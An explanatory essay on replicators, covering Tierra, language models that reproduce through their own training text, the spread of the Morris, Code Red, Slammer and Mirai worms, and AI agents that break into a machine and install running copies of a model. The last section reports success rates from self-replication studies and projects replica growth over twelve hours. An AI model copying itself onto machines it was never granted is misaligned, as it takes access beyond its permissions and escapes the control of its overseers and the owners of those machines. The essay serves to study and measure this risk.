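When selection favored short programs, evolution greatly reduced the number of instructions a program had to execute to reproduce. The shortest self-copying program that Ray found was 22 instructions long and executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. The same processor time could therefore produce almost six times as many offspring. Some programs became this short within 300 million executed instructions.

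In another run, Ray gave each program processor time in proportion to the memory it occupied. After 15 billion executed instructions, he found a program that was 36 instructions long but reserved space for 72. Selection favored this waste because the extra space, which served no other purpose, doubled the program's share of processor time. The program had also evolved a more efficient copying routine than the ancestor's, which helped it reproduce.

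This is a small example of selection for overuse, the fourth cause of crashes listed in the reindeer section. It didn't cause a crash because the reaper kept part of the memory free, but the reaper did not stop individual programs from taking more memory than they needed.

### What Ray built in

The initial boom is weak evidence for van Hateren's prediction. Ray wrote the ancestor to reproduce and put it in empty memory, so it was bound to multiply. The parasites, the resistant hosts and their cycles are better evidence, because Ray programmed none of them. He says the only ability he designed into the ancestor was copying itself.

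Even so, those results depended on his rules. He supplied the processor time, set the size of the memory and allowed programs to run one another's code, which parasites of this kind need to exist. The reaper prevents overcrowding, but it also penalises errors, which is why parasites die quickly when hosts are scarce. A different killing rule might produce a different cycle or none at all.

Within these rules, the programs evolved to reproduce and did nothing useful for people. Ray recognised this and quoted the theorist Peter Cariani, who warned that systems which evolve their own standards of success might be of little use to us because those standards could diverge from ours. Van Hateren made much the same argument about agents' goals more than twenty years later.

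Ray hoped to get useful work from such programs by rewarding them with extra processor time. Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, gives experimenters similar control. Ofria, Adami and colleagues describe it in *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms* as software for studying Darwinian evolution in populations of self-replicating programs. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, Avida adds fitness functions that boost reproduction, so experimenters can favour the properties they want. This resembles the animal husbandry that van Hateren mentions.

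Tierra is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a machine with its own instruction language. The real computer handles the programs inside it only as data, and they competed only with one another for resources that Ray had set aside. Ray confined them deliberately. His most urgent reason was that programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

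Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, doubted that real machine code could support much evolution, since almost any random change breaks it. He designed Tierra's language to tolerate changes, with only 32 instructions and with markers in place of exact memory addresses. This language allowed the programs to evolve, but it also meant that they could not run outside Tierra.

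## Language models that reproduce and evolve in the laboratory

Arend Hintze (2026) used replicators written in Python, a common programming language, to partly overcome the fragility that Ray saw in ordinary code. Hintze, who works on artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, released the study, *Self-Replicating Language Models*, as a preprint in November 2026. His replicators are language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. A model's output depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts example text well.

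The simplest way for a language model to reproduce is to copy the file that holds its weights, as some AI agents described in a later section do. The copies are exact, so they can multiply but can't evolve. Hintze looked for ways of reproducing in which the offspring inherit variation.

### How a text reproduces through a model

In his main method, the models inherit a text, which he calls the genome. A control program called the box carries out the cycle:

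1. The box gives a model a fixed prompt, and the model produces the genome as its answer.
2. The box runs the genome as a program, which sets up a new, untrained model.
3. The program trains the new model on the genome until the model has nearly memorised it.
4. The box gives the new model the same prompt, and the answer is the genome of the next generation.

The genome is both the building instructions and the text that the offspring learn to repeat. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed this double use for self-reproducing machines.

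A model picks each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it occasionally picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. The box fixes how random the choice is, so copy fidelity (the share of a replicator's offspring that are exact copies of it) depends only on how well the model has memorised the genome. The box also cuts every model off from the network and from other models' files, so a model cannot copy its parent's weights.

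The first genome was 1,791 characters long and built a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, or roughly one wrong character in 5,000. None of the changed copies could reproduce. To find out whether offspring could inherit a mutation, he added comments, which Python ignores. One model then misspelled a word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring inherited the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

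### Selection for accurate copying

Selection can improve a replicator only if some mutations change it slightly instead of breaking it. Hintze therefore moved settings such as model size and learning speed into 48 comment lines, which the training program read and added up. A mutation in one of these lines could shift a setting but not crash the program. He also gave the ancestor a copy fidelity of only 5.5 per cent, to leave room for improvement.

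The population had 100 places. In each generation, every organism received the same budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used what it needed for its own training first and the rest to produce offspring, which took one trillion operations each. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. On average only 1.3 of them were exact copies, so the ancestor was barely above the replacement level. The box then pooled all the offspring, including any that could not develop, and drew the next 100 organisms from them at random.

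This caused a severe bottleneck. With a copy fidelity of 5.5 per cent, one would expect only five or six exact copies among 100 offspring. In generations 1 to 3, 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable. Two mutations then rescued the population.

| Organism | Cost of its own training (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the mutation of generation 2 | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
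| With both mutations, generation 3 | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

Each mutation disabled two settings by deleting a line break. The first made the model slightly larger. Training then took more resources and the organism had fewer offspring, but the mutation spread because far more of those offspring worked. The second made the model learn faster. Over 16 generations, average copy fidelity rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. At the end, 88 of the 100 organisms were viable, and all of them carried both mutations.

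The population could not boom because the box never allowed more than 100 organisms. By the end, though, an organism left about 20 exact copies of itself per generation, so with unlimited computing power the population would have grown about twentyfold each generation.

### How selection for speed ended a population

An earlier experiment used the same ancestor and the same number of places but a different rule for choosing parents. Hintze drew each generation's parents in proportion to their copying speed, defined as one divided by the resources used in training. Eventually a mutation destroyed an organism's settings, and its model hardly trained at all. Because training used almost no resources, the organism counted as extremely fast, and it was drawn as a parent 99 times out of 100 in generation 17. Its model had not learned the genome, so its offspring could not replicate, and the population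 died out in generation 18.

The mutant's advantage must have been enormous. If the other 99 organisms all used the same training resources, a mutant would have to use about one ten-thousandth as much to expect 99 per cent of the draws. A fixed budget does not allow such an advantage. Under that rule, an organism that needed no resources to train would have 40 offspring, while 99 healthy neighbours with 24 each would have 2,376. The sterile offspring would make up less than 2 per cent of the next generation and leave no descendants. Success under a fixed budget depended on viable offspring, and no such takeover happened.

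The mutant had no offspring that could reproduce, so its true fitness was zero, but it spread because the experimenter's rule selected parents by speed. This is not quite evolutionary suicide, in which a harmful trait spreads because it helps individuals reproduce. In the wild, a sterile program would disappear because nobody would be selecting parents by speed. The experiment is more relevant to the control that van Hateren compares to animal husbandry, where people decide which agents reproduce. A flawed measure of success destroyed the whole population within a generation, and no organism had to be intelligent enough to exploit it.

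### What happens to the parts that selection ignores

Hintze also followed three single lineages for longer periods. At each step he tested several offspring and continued with the best one, so these lineages show which traits evolution keeps, but they had no population that could grow or crash.

In one lineage, he selected for copying that was accurate and used few operations. The genome also carried a short story, which had no function. The number of operations per copy fell from 60 trillion to 0.0026 trillion, a more than 20,000-fold reduction. The story lost words and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, which also reduced the computation needed for copying. Another lineage carried 100 facts that its model could answer questions about, but the answers did not affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

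The last lineage was judged only by its score in a simple game. The player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and its moves depended on 64 letters in the genome. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. It learned quickly because its training program deliberately varied only those 64 letters. Early on, a mutation elsewhere in the genome doubled the number of operations needed to make a copy, from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion. The lineage kept the mutation because the amount of computation did not count.

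As in Tierra, the amount of waste therefore depended on whether organisms had to use their own resources to copy themselves. When they did, selection made them very economical. The decay of the facts also supports part of van Hateren's argument about assigned goals, since evolution did not preserve something that made no difference to reproduction. But he also expects assigned goals to turn into the goal of reproduction, and none of these lineages had goals that could change in that way.

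### Meltdown and freezing

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation. In another experiment, Hintze avoided this by letting offspring inherit the weights directly. Each model produced a program that copied its parent's weights and changed a few of them at random. The program also contained instructions for the block game. Organisms whose program failed had a fitness of zero. For the others, each additional success in the game raised fitness by 20 per cent.

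He ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor had 10,761 weights and handled half of the game's trials correctly.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Changed weights per child, on average | Populations that died out | Viable organisms at generation 5,000 | Average score in the game at generation 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 75 | Not given | 57% |
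| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 12 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | None reported | 61% | 60% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | None reported | 75% | 57% |

He stopped 18 of the 400 populations early because they had become too slow to simulate. None came close to a perfect score. About 70 per cent of the text each model had to produce was the copying program itself, so a mutation that changed the text was more likely to damage reproduction than to improve play.

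The extinctions were cases of mutational meltdown. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a process in which harmful mutations accumulate and lower fitness until the population dies out. As a small population shrinks, chance has more influence on which organisms breed, so harmful mutations spread more easily and can shrink the population further.

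The meltdown was slow. At the highest rate, half of the 75 populations that died out lasted more than 1,327 generations. The survivors refilled all 100 places each generation, so a population was safe until nearly all its offspring failed. The chance that all 100 fail in one generation is practically zero when each has a 26 per cent chance of being viable, and about 13 per cent when each has only a 2 per cent chance.

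This weakens the protection that van Hateren expects from fast multiplication, because multiplying the best organisms doesn't help if even the best are getting worse. Here a single survivor could have refilled the whole population in one generation, but 75 populations still died out.

Twelve other populations at the highest rate escaped by freezing, meaning they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had turned most of the line that changes the weights into a comment, so the program still ran and copied the weights but no longer altered them. Hintze counted a population as frozen when no child had differed from its parent in any weight for 20 generations.

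A frozen organism, which copies itself exactly, has an advantage because none of its children inherits a new harmful mutation. Suppose that mutations make one in ten children of a normal parent unable to reproduce. A frozen parent then leaves 11 per cent more viable children. Unless chance eliminates its descendants early, they grow from 1 per cent to half of the population in about 44 generations. The advantage is much smaller at the lowest mutation rate, where only about 3 per cent of children carry any change. That may be why Hintze reports freezing only at the highest rate.

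He then tried to prevent it by giving a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent. All 80 populations, 20 at each mutation rate, died out. The rule did not make the changed children any better, and some populations melted down. In others, too few children differed from their parents. At the lowest rate, about three children in 100 carry a change. Even if every changed child works, there is a 4 per cent chance in each generation that no child qualifies as a parent, so a population would last about 25 generations on average.

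### Exact copying and van Hateren's agents

These results seem to contradict van Hateren, whose agents vary more when they do badly. In Hintze's experiments, selection favoured accurate copying, which ended evolution in twelve populations. He argues that the same could happen to any replicator able to copy itself perfectly. Selection also lowers mutation rates in living organisms, but not to zero, because greater accuracy requires more resources and further improvements eventually bring too little benefit for selection to act on. A computer, however, can copy a file exactly using very few resources.

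Selection can lower mutation rates even when this is a long-term disadvantage. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, measured which mutation rate let digital organisms adapt fastest. Natural selection failed to produce that rate on rugged fitness landscapes, where a population often has to pass through worse designs to reach better ones. Harmful mutations affect an organism immediately, while the benefit of a rare good one may come many generations later.

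Hintze's results differ from van Hateren's largely because of the environment. In van Hateren's simulation it kept changing, so a population that varied too little fell behind. Hintze's game never changed, so a population that stopped varying lost only the chance of a better score. Biologists find both patterns. According to *Stress-induced mutagenesis*, well-adapted populations in a constant environment should evolve lower mutation rates, while badly adapted ones often evolve higher rates. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that mutation rates in the bacterium *E. coli* rose under lethal stress and fell again once the cells had adapted.

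Van Hateren's design still has a difficulty, because its agents must keep the ability to vary more even while they are doing well. During a long calm period, agents that lose this ability have an advantage because they avoid harmful mutations. When conditions change, a population of exact copiers has almost no way to start mutating again. Whether the ability survives depends on how often the environment changes compared with how fast exact copiers spread, so an experiment with a constant environment can't test it.

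An environment can also make freezing impossible. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with more than 500,000 random programs of 32 bytes each. In every round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced, and programs could not change this rate. Programs that could copy themselves appeared anyway. The early ones needed all 32 bytes for copying, but compact ones that needed only a few bytes later replaced them. Because programs could not avoid mutations, selection favored the compact ones, which more often kept working after a mutation. They used the remaining bytes to solve mathematical problems, which the system rewarded with more opportunities to reproduce.

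Freezing would not prevent a boom, because a frozen replicator produces fewer defective offspring than a mutating one and can multiply at least as fast. Freezing would stop the gradual change of goals that van Hateren predicts, but it would also leave every member of the population with the same weaknesses, so one change in the environment could affect them all.

### What it costs to copy a real model

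Most of these replicators had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights and could do almost nothing except reproduce. Hintze also tried to reproduce Qwen3-0.6B, a general language model that is very small by current standards, with 600 million weights. Its genome can't contain everything it has learned, so the child must learn from its parent. The parent writes a large amount of text, and a new model with random weights trains to predict that text as the parent would.

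Training a child on 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long. The child copied the genome exactly in 11 of 16 tests, but it kept much less of the parent's ability. Hintze gave both models seven standard tests, and the child scored about a third as far above random guessing as its parent did. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with the parent's 79.

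He had not shown that such a lineage can continue. One child, trained on 800 million tokens, produced a genome used to train a grandchild on 100 million tokens, and that grandchild had no viable offspring. More training might fix this, but each generation would probably lose more ability. If every generation recovered a third of the previous one's margin, a great-grandchild would have about 4 per cent of the original's.

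Cost also limits a boom. If every model had its own H200 and produced a child every two days, twenty doublings would take 40 days. At the rental prices above, those doublings would cost between $105 million and $210 million and produce about a million models, most of them many generations removed from the original and much less capable. Hintze estimates that a better copy, trained on 10 billion tokens, would keep about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. Producing 100 such children on a single consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years.

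A model as small as Qwen3-0.6B could not have designed the process either. Hintze asked various models to write a self-reproducing genome. Five of nine leading models succeeded, but the smallest model to succeed had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

### Copying a model and then training it further

A method that needs less computation would be for a model to copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy, which means training it a little further on new text. The offspring would inherit both the weights and the collection of training text, and the collection would change from one generation to the next. This would preserve the parent's abilities and require only one short training run. Hintze considers it the remaining route for capable models but did not test it, and he knows of no study in which such a collection was inherited, mutated and selected.

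Such a lineage could also freeze by skipping the fine-tuning. Freezing was an advantage because most random changes were harmful, but a capable model might choose its changes well enough to make varying worthwhile.

Zhang and Li (2026) provide some evidence that models can do this. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, they gave a model with 27 billion weights the tools to inspect and edit its own weights. In each generation the model proposed eight edits, and the researchers kept the best one if it improved the score on 500 hidden mathematics problems. The edited model then proposed the next edits. Over five generations the score rose from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent, although none of the edits in the fifth generation helped. Keeping the best of eight favours edits that were partly lucky on those problems, so the score on a separate set of problems not used for selection is a fairer measure. That score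 rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a larger gain of 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems for another model of that size. Models can also pass on improvements without changing their weights. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, notes handed down over five generations raised a smaller model's success rate from 45 to 84 per cent, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*.

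In Zhang and Li's experiment, each accepted edit produced a model that replaced the previous one, so there was a single lineage and it never multiplied. The researchers also tested every edit before the next generation inherited it. A lineage reproducing on its own would have to use its own resources to run such tests or accept that some of its offspring would be worse. If it skipped the tests, exact copying might again do better than copying with edits.

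## Internet worms: fast growth without evolution

An internet worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. Unlike Hintze's language models and the programs in Tierra, which ran on computing power that an experimenter had set aside, a worm runs on computers whose owners never agreed to host it. The terms for animal populations fit worms well. A birth is the infection of a machine, a death is the removal of a copy, and the carrying capacity is roughly the number of machines with the weakness that the worm exploits. Restarting an infected machine often removes the copy, but the machine can be infected again. A patch, a software update that repairs the weakness, lowers the carrying capacity.

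The first programs called worms were meant to be useful. Researchers at Xerox built some around 1980 for jobs such as posting announcements across a network. Moore, Shannon and claffy write in *Code-Red* that researchers gave up on worms as tools once they realised how dire a malfunction could be.

### The Morris worm and its faulty limit

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris released a worm onto the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. To limit crowding, each copy checked for other copies on the same machine. If it found another, one of the two, chosen at random, would shut down. If this rule had worked perfectly, each machine would have ended up with a single copy.

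Morris added an exception because he worried that administrators would exploit the rule by faking a copy, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who analysed the worm during the outbreak, writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) that one copy in seven never looked for others and so became "immortal". eWeek instead reports that the worm made an extra copy after every seventh "yes" from a machine that already had one. In both versions, about one re-infection in seven added a copy that stayed.

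A machine infected n times would therefore collect about n/7 permanent copies. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. If all had succeeded, the machine would have been running about 32 permanent copies, each searching for more machines to infect.

Two other faults made this worse. A copy due to shut down kept working for some time first, so temporary copies overlapped. The check for other copies could also fail on a heavily loaded machine, leaving both copies running. Crowding normally slows a population's growth, but here it disabled the rule meant to limit the number of copies.

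The worm overloaded machines quickly. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine, a measure of how many processes are competing to run, rose from its normal level of under 10 to 100 in about an hour. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68. Early the next morning, a friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping the worm, but overloaded machines and networks delayed the message by more than a day.

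Spafford estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 machines were affected, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet, whose size was itself known only approximately. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimates up to 6,000. The total cost is much less certain, and an often-quoted range is $100,000 to $10 million. GAO lists lost computer time and staff time but no permanent damage.

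### Code Red and the logistic curve

Code Red spread among web servers in July 2001. In its first version, every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, so most attempts reached machines that already had the worm or were immune to it. On 19 July a second version appeared in which each copy tried different random addresses. It was otherwise the same, but it infected machines at 359,104 addresses in under 14 hours.

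A worm that searches at random should follow the logistic growth described in the reindeer section. While few machines are infected, almost every vulnerable machine that a copy finds is a new victim. As the worm spreads, growth slows because copies increasingly find machines that already have it. Once 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines are infected, nine out of ten finds are wasted.

The measurements fit the logistic equation well. Moore and colleagues found that growth was exponential from about 11:00 to 16:30 UTC and then slowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives the doubling time as about 37 minutes, or a growth rate r of 0.019 per minute. The equation predicts that growth peaks at rK/4, when the population is half its carrying capacity K. With K at 359,000, this is about 1,700 new infections per minute. The measured peak was just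 over 2,000, but some data from around that time are missing, so the true peak may have been higher.

The fit was poorer near the top of the curve. Owners had repaired or disconnected some machines. At midnight UTC on a preset date, the worm's copies stopped spreading and began attacking a White House website, although some vulnerable machines were still uninfected.

The same calendar allowed Code Red to start spreading again on 1 August. This time it reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight, and in its fastest hour it gained 29,710, or about 500 per minute. Moore and colleagues attribute the smaller total to patching. Patching also slows growth, because each random attempt is less likely to find a vulnerable machine. The fall in K from 359,000 to 275,000 would reduce the peak rate by about 40 per cent, but the rate fell by three quarters, so something else must have slowed the worm too.

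Counts of addresses are reliable only over short periods. Between 2 and 16 August, the researchers saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers regularly give customers new addresses, so one infected machine can be counted many times. Other machines are missing from the count because they share an address.

### How Slammer choked its own growth

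Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore and colleagues estimate that in the first minute its population doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, which is about 260 times as fast as Code Red's. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses, but the true number was probably higher because an error in the worm's random-number generator kept some copies from ever reaching the researchers' monitors.

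Early on, the average copy of the worm made about 4,000 infection attempts per second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses and 75,000 vulnerable machines, so about one attempt in 57,000 would reach a vulnerable machine. Each copy would then infect a new machine roughly every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured one.

After about three minutes, growth stopped following the logistic curve. The total rate of attempts levelled off abruptly at just over 55 million per second. If 75,000 copies had each kept up 4,000 attempts per second, the total would have been 300 million per second, more than five times as many. The copies had run short of bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry in a given time. New copies added little because they shared connections that earlier copies had already filled. Some networks failed completely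 under the load.

Congestion probably slowed the last part of Slammer's spread considerably. A population growing logistically from one copy, and doubling every 8.5 seconds at first, would reach 90 per cent of 75,000 machines in just under three minutes, but Slammer took up to ten.

Slammer is the clearest measured case of replicators exhausting a shared resource. Its growth stalled when it ran out of spare bandwidth, but it did not crash as the reindeer did after depleting the old lichen. A full connection can carry just as much data in the next second, so Slammer's growth did not destroy the bandwidth that existing copies depended on.

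Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and failures of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The paper attributes most of the disruption to infected machines that sent data as fast as they could. This often filled a site's internet connection and cut off all its other computers.

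### Mirai and the competition for devices

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected devices such as home routers, security cameras and video recorders. It turned them into a botnet, a group of machines that an operator controls remotely and can use to overwhelm a website with traffic. Mirai was less independent than the earlier worms because infected devices found new victims, but a separate program run by the operators installed the copies. It was still a replicator, since each infected device helped infect others.

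*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, follows Mirai over seven months. The botnet infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. The researchers give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but this can describe only part of the growth, because at that rate 11,000 devices would have become hundreds of millions by the end of the 20 hours. They suggest that weak devices, slow connections or the program that installed the malware may have limited its spread.

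In September the population was fairly stable at 200,000 to 300,000. A copy did not survive a restart, so new infections must have been replacing the lost ones at about the same rate. At the end of November one variant began infecting an additional kind of router, and the total briefly reached 600,000.

By then there were many rival strains, because someone had published Mirai's source code on 30 September and other operators had released their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests several independent operators. When Mirai took over a device, it shut down competing infections, including other strains of Mirai, and closed some of the routes by which they could return. Copies of the Morris worm, by contrast, had piled up on a machine until it stalled.

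Mirai strains with the same targets competed in the ecological sense, since they could gain devices at one another's expense. The researchers estimated each strain's relative size from how often infected devices looked up its control servers through one large American internet provider. The original botnet dominated in late September and early October, but two newer ones overtook it in mid-October. Some operators also attacked one another directly. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 addresses used by control servers.

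### How the outbreaks declined

| Worm | Doubling time | Recorded size | What ended or slowed growth | Last trace in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Not measured | 3,000–6,000 machines (estimate) | Overloaded machines, disconnection and repairs | Early December, a month after release |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | 359,104 addresses | Saturation, some repairs and a built-in stop date | Still active in late August, five weeks after the July outbreak |
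| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 74,856 addresses | Congestion, then saturation | Measurements end after 12 hours |
| Mirai, 2016 | 75 minutes at first | About 600,000 devices | Patches and probably action by network operators | About 100,000 devices in late February 2017, almost seven months after release |

Only the Morris worm seems to have disappeared during the period studied. GAO reports that experts removed it from most sites within two days, but Spafford notes that a few copies were still trying to infect machines in early December.

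Code Red lasted longer because many owners ignored it. Moore and colleagues tested samples of the machines infected on 19 July to see whether their owners had installed the patch. In the last week of July the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return. The share doubled from 32 to 64 per cent after the worm began spreading again. Active infections rose each morning and fell each evening. Many of the machines were probably office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

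Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. An hour is more than 400 times as long as Slammer initially took to double. Moore and colleagues conclude that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

Mirai's decline was uneven. Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon after the November outbreak, and by 10 December the European networks that had suddenly become prominent in the botnet had dropped back. Between late September and late February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 per cent on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 90 per cent on VNPT's in Vietnam. It rose on a few other networks, including more than thirtyfold on Telefónica de Argentina's, but these gains totalled only about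 10,500 devices, compared with an overall decrease of about 233,000. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that certain operators had acted against the botnet. If Mirai had just been running out of vulnerable devices, the losses would probably have been spread more evenly.

Mirai may also have lasted because it used little of each device's bandwidth. Most infected devices used less than 250 bytes per second to search for victims, compared with about 1.5 million for Slammer. An owner whose camera still worked had little reason to restart or replace it.

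### What the outbreaks cost

Nobody has measured the full cost of any of these outbreaks. Moore and colleagues quote an estimate by the research firm Computer Economics of $2.6 billion for Code Red and Code Red II, a separate worm that infected the same kinds of machines in August. This comes to about $7,200 for each address infected on 19 July. That seems high, since many of the machines belonged to homes and small businesses, but the estimate may include costs to people whose machines were never infected.

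Individual losses are easier to establish. In October 2016, a Mirai attack probably aimed at gaming services overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic. Many users could not reach Amazon, PayPal or Twitter. Sony estimated that the attack cost it about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*.

The number of copies a worm makes is a poor guide to the damage it does. Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, but it disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre. Slammer's harm was mostly a by-product of its reproduction, as van Hateren's argument about wasted resources would suggest. Most of Mirai's harm came from what its operators did with the infected devices, so it depended on their intentions as well as on how many devices they controlled.

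### Where the new variants came from

The worms lacked two of van Hateren's three conditions, open-ended design and an estimate of their own fitness, yet they multiplied exponentially and wasted other people's resources. Booms and waste therefore require neither intelligence nor evolution. The worms offer less support for his claim about waves of extinction, because steep falls in their numbers were usually caused by human action or, in Code Red's case, by a date its author had chosen.

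People also supplied the variation. A revision of its code made Code Red so fast, and Mirai's operators wrote dozens of variants. Competition among those variants resembles natural selection, but the changes did not arise during copying and did not reliably help. One Mirai strain whose operators kept adding features ranked only 19th of the 33 groups in lookups, while the strain with the highest peak showed no such changes.

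These worms changed only when someone rewrote them. Slammer stayed the same throughout its outbreak, which helped defenders recognise and block its traffic. Mirai was harder to defend against because its operators kept releasing new variants. Even when a worm did not change, defenders often acted too late. Too few people had installed the patches for Code Red and Slammer, although Microsoft had released them 23 days before the July outbreak of Code Red and about six months before Slammer appeared.

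Michael Bailey, a researcher who studied Mirai, told Engadget that some worms change their appearance and behaviour as they spread. But adapting Mirai to a new type of processor always required human work. Bailey thinks AI might automate that work, which would remove one limit on how quickly a worm can reach new kinds of machines.

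## AI agents that copy themselves to other machines

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it run commands on a computer and react to the results. Unlike an ordinary worm, which can spread only in ways its author foresaw, an agent can work out some of the steps for itself. Several teams have measured how well such agents can copy themselves, and so how close AI has come to autonomous reproduction, the first of van Hateren's three conditions.

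In 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University found that one model made running copies of itself in 50 per cent of trials and another did so in 90 per cent, though neither had to get into another machine first. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into 20 kinds of task. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20.

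### From 6 to 81 per cent

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a security research lab, were the first to report the whole sequence, from getting into a machine to running a copy on it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they gave each agent one instruction, to get into a named machine, install a model there and start it. They had built the target machine with a single easy weakness. A run succeeded if the installed model answered a request.

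Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights, which are public. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. The study's best-known result, a rise from 6 to 81 per cent, comes from this second group. Those Claude agents were not strictly replicators, because they copied another model.

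The table shows how three versions of Claude Opus progressed through the sequence. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. With refusals included, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72 per cent of runs.

| Version and release date | Runs | Got into the machine | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
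| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |

All three versions got into the machine almost every time. The improvement came from the later steps, which resemble ordinary system administration. With so few runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be from about 65 to 90 per cent, but the difference from Opus 4 is far too large to be due to chance.

The models that actually copied themselves succeeded less often. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights and needs only one data-centre processor, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 per cent. GPT-5.4 had the same success rate when it installed Qwen3.6-27B. A larger Qwen model, with 122 billion weights, succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, or 19 per cent.

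A replicator's offspring must also be able to reproduce. Air and colleagues therefore started new runs from copies that the larger Qwen model had made. These copies succeeded in 9 per cent of runs against a second target, and the next generation succeeded in 6 per cent against a third. The copies still got into the target machine in more than nine in ten runs, so most failures again came during copying. The targets differed, so the decline does not prove that each generation was worse than its parent.

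In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, without human help after the first instruction. It made the three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. This single chain shows that such spread can happen, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

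### Thirteen thousand replicas in twelve hours

Palisade also built a simulator that projects these results forward. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Opus reached 13,000 replicas in the simulator within twelve hours. That is about 13.7 doublings from a single copy, with a doubling time of about 53 minutes, which is longer than Code Red's 37 minutes but shorter than Mirai's initial 75.

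This fits the measurements by Air and colleagues, in which each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose every replica makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81 per cent of attempts succeed. The population then multiplies by 1.81 in each round, and sixteen rounds produce about 13,000 replicas. The next table uses the same calculation, rather than Palisade's simulator, for the other success rates.

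| Success rate per attempt | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time | Replicas after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Opus 4.6 installing a Qwen model | 53 minutes | 13,000 |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B copying itself | 1.8 hours | 96 |
| 19% | The larger Qwen model, first target | 3 hours | 16 |
| 6% | Its copies, third target | 9 hours | 2 or 3 |

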